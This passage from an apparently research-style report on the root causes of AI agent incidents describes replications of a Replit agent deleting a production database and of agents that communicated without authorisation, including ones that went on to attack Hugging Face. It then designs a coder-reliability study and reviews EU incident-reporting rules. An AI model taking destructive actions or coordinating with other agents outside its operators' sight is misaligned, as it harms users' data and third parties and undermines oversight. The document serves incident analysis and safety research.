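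These checks found 66 of 80 unsupported sentences that the researchers had planted. In a separate trial, the reviews and checks rejected all 8 faulty builds, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. The researchers also found seven replications in which the hazard was not the only difference between the control and the incident version. Five of those seven had counted as supported. In four other replications, the agent's input contained a sentence about a deadline or scoring that was not in the report. Removing it made almost no difference, with harm in 27 of 57 sessions compared with 27 of 59.

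These checks are also limited in a more basic way, because they compare the rebuild with the report, not with the event. If the report names the wrong cause, a faithful rebuild will test that cause and may still show that it produces harm. Neutral defaults have a similar weakness. When the system prompt is unknown, an ordinary one is a reasonable substitute, but the original may have been unusual in a way that affected the outcome.

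According to SaaStr, Replit's agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. In the rebuild of that incident, running tests deletes the data as a side effect, and an agent could run them without realising that they would delete anything. The experiment is good evidence that separating the databases would prevent this kind of accident, and the same separation would probably have protected SaaStr's data. But the experiment provides little evidence about why Replit's agent issued its commands, or whether better training would have stopped it.

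Wang, Alam and colleagues accept that a failed replication does not disprove a report. They argue that a successful one is still useful because it shows that the incident can happen today, even if the original agent used another model. That helps a developer decide what to test before a release, but it doesn't help a coder who needs to label the cause of a particular event in 2025. Wang, Alam and colleagues also suggest filling in the missing context in several plausible ways and running each version, which would at least show how much the result depends on guesses.

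Like the but-for test, replication can't identify a single root cause when several conditions were necessary. The Replit control removes the shared database, but keeping the database and blocking changes during the freeze should also prevent the deletion, so the shared database and the missing block would both pass the test as causes. In ROGUE-AI's trials of safeguards, requiring a simulated user to approve actions eliminated harm in all 135 sessions, so a missing approval step could often count as a cause alongside the original hazard.

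The researchers found the same pattern when they returned to 208 harmful sessions and changed one element at a time just before the harmful step. At least one change sharply reduced the harm in 118 sessions, and two or more changes each did so in 62 of those.

Replication is more informative when investigators have already established the details. Wang, Alam and colleagues used the published accounts of the Hugging Face incident to test how the agents began to cooperate. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents on separate tasks and made half of the tasks impossible to finish by giving the decryption key for each to a different agent. A configuration file listed a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help there. When the file listed a read-only copy of the service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

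OpenAI thinks its agents' unauthorised communication began with their training to work in teams. The experiment can't rule that out, but it shows that another company's model can behave similarly without OpenAI's training. It also supports OpenAI's emphasis on impossible tasks, since none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the message board. The experiment didn't cover the later decision to attack Hugging Face, so the evidence for what caused that decision still comes from the transcripts.

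## What should a reliability study do, and what would each result show?

To find out whether two people who read the same public report would name the same cause, researchers would need to have people independently code agent incidents from public sources. Rebuilding an incident can show that a hazard is dangerous, but it can't measure this agreement. The coding wouldn't require access to any company's files, and about 300 incidents would be enough for a useful answer.

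### Choosing the incidents

Researchers should sample separately from each disclosure route: harm in the field, researchers' demonstrations, vulnerability disclosures and developers' own tests. A simple random sample, like the 150 incidents that *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* used to measure agreement, describes a collection as a whole. But 150 random records from AIR would include only about 28 safety failures, the class that covers accidents like the Replit deletion.

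A reliability study also needs different types of source within each route. If every field incident came from news coverage and every vulnerability from a technical advisory, nobody could tell whether the events or the documents caused a difference in agreement.

Some routes have too few incidents to supply 75 each for a sample of 300. Wang, Alam and colleagues found only 28 eligible incidents from developers' evaluations, and only 29 of their 199 incidents rely on news alone. Researchers could include every incident from the rare routes and fill the rest of the sample from the common ones. They should also limit how many incidents come from one publisher, since a few publishers supply much of AIR.

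### How precise would the result be?

The approximate standard error of Cohen's kappa is:

SE = √(Po(1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

Here n is the number of incidents, and Po and Pe are again the observed and chance agreement. When a model relabelled 72 ROGUE-AI incidents, Po was 0.76 and Pe was 0.21, which gives a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, or ±0.12. With 300 incidents it would be ±0.06, so a kappa of 0.70 would have an interval of 0.64 to 0.76 instead of 0.58 to 0.82.

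Comparing groups requires more data. If 150 of the incidents have full sources and 150 have limited ones, the interval is about ±0.09 for each kappa and about ±0.12 for the difference between them. The study would detect a drop from 0.80 to 0.50 but could easily miss one from 0.70 to 0.60. For a group of 28 incidents, the interval for kappa is about ±0.20.

The formula fails when coders agree on every incident, because it then gives a standard error of zero even for a handful of incidents. It also assumes that incidents are independent. Researchers can check this assumption by resampling whole publishers, as Kumar and colleagues did with website hosts.

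### Preparing the source packets

Someone who will not code the incidents should prepare a packet of sources for each one, using a fixed search and a fixed cut-off date. They should save copies of the sources because explanations change, as they did twice in six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The packet should contain the full sources, since the writer of a summary has already selected the facts. It should leave out database labels but keep the sources' errors and contradictions, which are part of what the study is testing.

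Coders who search for documents themselves may find different ones, and giving every coder the same packet hides this cause of disagreement. A second person could prepare separate packets for 40 of the incidents, and the researchers could then compare the facts in each pair of packets.

Three coders who did not write the codebook should each read all 300 packets, which would take each coder 200 hours at 40 minutes per packet. They can practise on incidents outside the sample, but they should not see or discuss each other's labels until everyone has finished. They should use only the packet and mark any incident they already knew about, so an analyst can check whether prior knowledge affected the scores.

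### Coding the facts before the cause

In the first stage, coders answer the five checklist questions about limits, permissions and alerts by marking each fact as present, absent or disputed. "Absent" means that the packet doesn't mention the fact, so a statement that nobody set a limit counts as "present". Coders then judge whether the packet has enough information to establish a cause. The form should lock these answers before the second stage, because a coder who has already chosen "missing limit" as the cause may treat the lack of any mention of a limit as confirmation.

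In the second stage, coders list every cause that the packet supports, copy a supporting passage for each, and use the codebook's stopping rule to choose one as the root cause. If no passage supports any cause, they enter "cannot be determined" and name the missing fact.

Coders should also record how confident they are. The outside engineer in Bajaj's study described four of the 20 cases as ambiguous and had only medium confidence in three. Those notes help identify definitions that may need work despite the perfect score.

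### Which scores to calculate

Researchers should measure agreement on whether the packet is sufficient separately from agreement on the cause. Suppose two coders both consider the packet sufficient for 120 of 300 incidents, both consider it insufficient for 110, and disagree about the other 70. They agree on sufficiency in 230 cases, or 77%. If they name the same cause for 102 of the 120, their agreement on the cause is 85%. But they both consider the packet sufficient and name the same cause for only 102 of all 300 incidents, or 34%, so publishing only the 85% would make the public record look much more informative than it is.

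The researchers should calculate these scores for each disclosure route and type of source, using the labels coders assigned before any discussion. They should also compare agreement on the single root cause with agreement on the full set of causes. Suppose both coders attribute a deletion to an overly broad access token and the lack of a deletion delay, but one chooses the token as the root cause and the other chooses the missing delay. If this happens often, the coders understand the incidents in the same way but need a clearer rule for choosing the root cause.

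MIT suggests a similar change to its tracker, in which a model would score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. These scores would show when a second cause was nearly as important as the first.

### What each combination of results would mean

The meaning of an agreement score depends on how much information the coders had. The researchers could call a packet full if it contains answers to at least four of the five checklist questions, and thin if it contains answers to at most two. They should set these thresholds, and the kappa values that count as high and low, before coding begins.

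The figures in the table are invented. Each row describes 100 incidents for which both coders named a cause, with chance agreement of 21%.

| Information and agreement | Invented result | What it would show | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports, high agreement | Packets answer 4.6 of 5 questions on average; coders agree on 88 causes (κ = 0.85) | The labels are usable | Check some of them against fuller evidence |
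| Thin reports, high agreement | Packets answer 1.2 questions; coders agree on 84 causes (κ = 0.80), but only 20 of those have a passage that states the cause | Coders share an inference or follow a default rule | Treat the unsupported labels as guesses |
| Full reports, low agreement | Packets answer 4.5 questions; coders agree on 52 causes (κ = 0.39), and 40 of the 48 disagreements involve the same two categories | The categories or the stopping rule are faulty | Revise them and test them on new incidents |
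| Thin reports, low agreement | Packets answer 1.3 questions; coders agree on 41 causes (κ = 0.25) | The record cannot answer the question | Find better sources or ask a broader question |

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) comes close to the first row. Two raters with the full record of the agent's actions and the models' reasoning classified 30 cases in which language models had misjudged whether an agent completed its task. They agreed on the cause in 29 cases (κ = 0.96). The paper attributes the agreement to categories based on concrete, observable behaviour. The study by In and colleagues, whose experts often disagreed despite having complete logs, is closer to the third row.

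High agreement on reports with little detail is the easiest result to misinterpret. Coders might assume that any agent that deleted a database had excessive permissions and that any agent that leaked data lacked a filter. Kappa would still be high because the labels vary from case to case, even though the coders inferred them all from the type of harm. A codebook could create the same problem by telling coders to enter "missing" whenever a report doesn't mention a limit. To detect this, someone who hasn't seen the labels could read only the quoted passages and write down what cause, if any, each one states.

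Coders may also agree that a report has too little detail to establish a cause. This suggests that the codebook works, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix. Researchers should therefore report agreement on "cannot be determined" separately from agreement on a specific cause.

Coders may disagree on thin reports because facts are missing or because the categories are poor. If the same coders also disagree on detailed reports, the researchers should fix the codebook first.

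Databases could require a test of agreement between coders before they adopt a new set of categories. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for definitions clear enough to resolve disputes and strongly prefers peer review or academic validation, but its principles do not include such a test.

### A second round with fuller sources

For some incidents, a company postmortem, court file or outside investigation will become available after the cut-off date. The researchers could select 60 of these incidents and recruit two new groups of coders, one to read the original packets and the other to read packets that include the later documents.

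The first group is needed because new coders will change some labels even if the facts stay the same. If its labels matched the original ones in 45 of the 60 incidents (75%) and the second group's matched in 30 (50%), the 25-point gap would suggest that the new facts had changed the labels. With 60 incidents in each group, a rough 95% interval for the gap would run from 8 to 42 points, so the study could establish that thin reports mislead coders but could only roughly estimate how often.

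### What the study could not show

Even with a kappa of 0.95, researchers could not tell how often agents cause harm, because incident reports don't measure how much people use agents. McGregor compares the problem to road safety, where people want to know the risk per mile travelled.

The study also couldn't show the causes of incidents that never became public. Even its totals would be misleading, because the researchers would choose how many incidents to take from each route.

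### Which reporting fields would help most?

If coders agree on detailed reports but not on sparse ones, better reporting will help more than better categories. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report include redacted activity logs, the exact versions of the model and system, and a description of what each tool allowed the agent to do. Developers would keep the more sensitive records, such as complete logs and details of how the agent obtained access to a tool, for investigators.

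None of their 18 kinds of information covers who received an alert or when, so coders would still struggle to decide whether an incident went undetected. A few short fields would fill this and the other common gaps. The table compares these fields with the information required under the EU's final code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Field | What it would tell a coder | Required under the EU code? |
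|---|---|---|
| Relevant limits and where someone set them | Whether a limit was missing | Not by name, though the "inputs used" might include an instruction |
| Whether each control held, failed or was bypassed | Whether a limit was unenforced | Partly: failed or circumvented systemic risk mitigations |
| The agent's permissions and who granted them | Whether the agent exceeded its authority | Not by name |
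| Time of the first alert, who received it and when the harm became irreversible | Whether anyone noticed in time | No, only the incident's start and end dates |

The field on controls would probably help most, because the sources for 80% of AIR's records do not mention how any control performed. The field on permissions would have helped in the Kiro case, where Amazon and its employees emphasised different causes.

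### What current rules and standards require

The code, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to report the chain of events for each serious incident and a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them. Signatories must also state which required facts they do not yet have, so a reader could tell a missing fact from a safeguard that did not exist. But the code does not specify a method for the analysis, a list of causes or a rule for when to stop tracing causes.

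The root cause analysis can come well after the first report. Companies must send an initial report within 2 days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must update that report at least every four weeks and submit the full analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

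This delay is sensible. Suppose a signatory learned on 20 July that its agents had carried out a breach like the one at Hugging Face. It would have to report by 25 July, but the investigations that changed the explanation of that breach came out on 26 August. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Coders should therefore wait for the final version of a report or record which version they read.

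The code will produce few reports that outsiders can study. It is voluntary, and its drafters assumed that the underlying obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. It does not target companies that only connect such a model to their own database. The reports go to authorities, which must keep them confidential. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a form whose fields match the code.

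A separate duty covers high-risk AI systems, including those in sensitive areas such as medical care. In its *AI Act* (2025) notice inviting comments on draft guidance, the European Commission expected this duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since moved its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

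An international standard for incident reports is also being prepared. Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, describes a working draft with 36 data elements, which builds on 29 from the OECD. The draft has a target date of October 2027. Incident analysis is one of its five categories, but the largest category describes the harm. The draft does not cover who must report an incident or to whom. It could make reports easier to compare, but companies would still need another reason to write them.

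The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is planning guidance on responding to incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes one workstream for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse and malfunction. Prompt injection would belong to the first and an accidental deletion to the second. If the two workstreams adopt different reporting fields, researchers will find it harder to compare causes across them.

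### Privacy, security and legal exposure

Activity logs can contain personal data and business secrets, but the short fields are much less risky to publish. A report on the PocketOS deletion could state that the token allowed the agent to delete storage volumes and that the owner did not know this, without revealing anything about a customer. Companies could publish such fields and keep the full logs for investigators. The EU code requires signatories to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but this does not help if the information was never recorded. According to the code, relevant information may also be lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident.

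Details of a failed control could also help attackers. A company can reasonably withhold them until it has fixed the flaw, as long as it notes the omission in the report. Otherwise, coders might conclude that no control existed.

Legal exposure is harder to reduce, because a company's report can become evidence against it. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. Ezell and colleagues say uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents at all.

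An aviation safety manual on Uniting Aviation recommends protecting mandatory reports and adding a voluntary system, because mandatory systems tend to collect more about hardware than about human performance. Similarly, a mandatory report on an agent incident might include the agent's access settings but not why an employee granted that access. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, proposes a mandatory federal repository alongside a channel for anonymous reports. Engineers might be more candid there, but coders would find anonymous reports harder to match with other accounts of the same event.

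A regulator could avoid some of these trade-offs by running the reliability study itself. Two coders could independently classify the confidential final reports, and the regulator could publish only the agreement scores and the totals. However, Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth.
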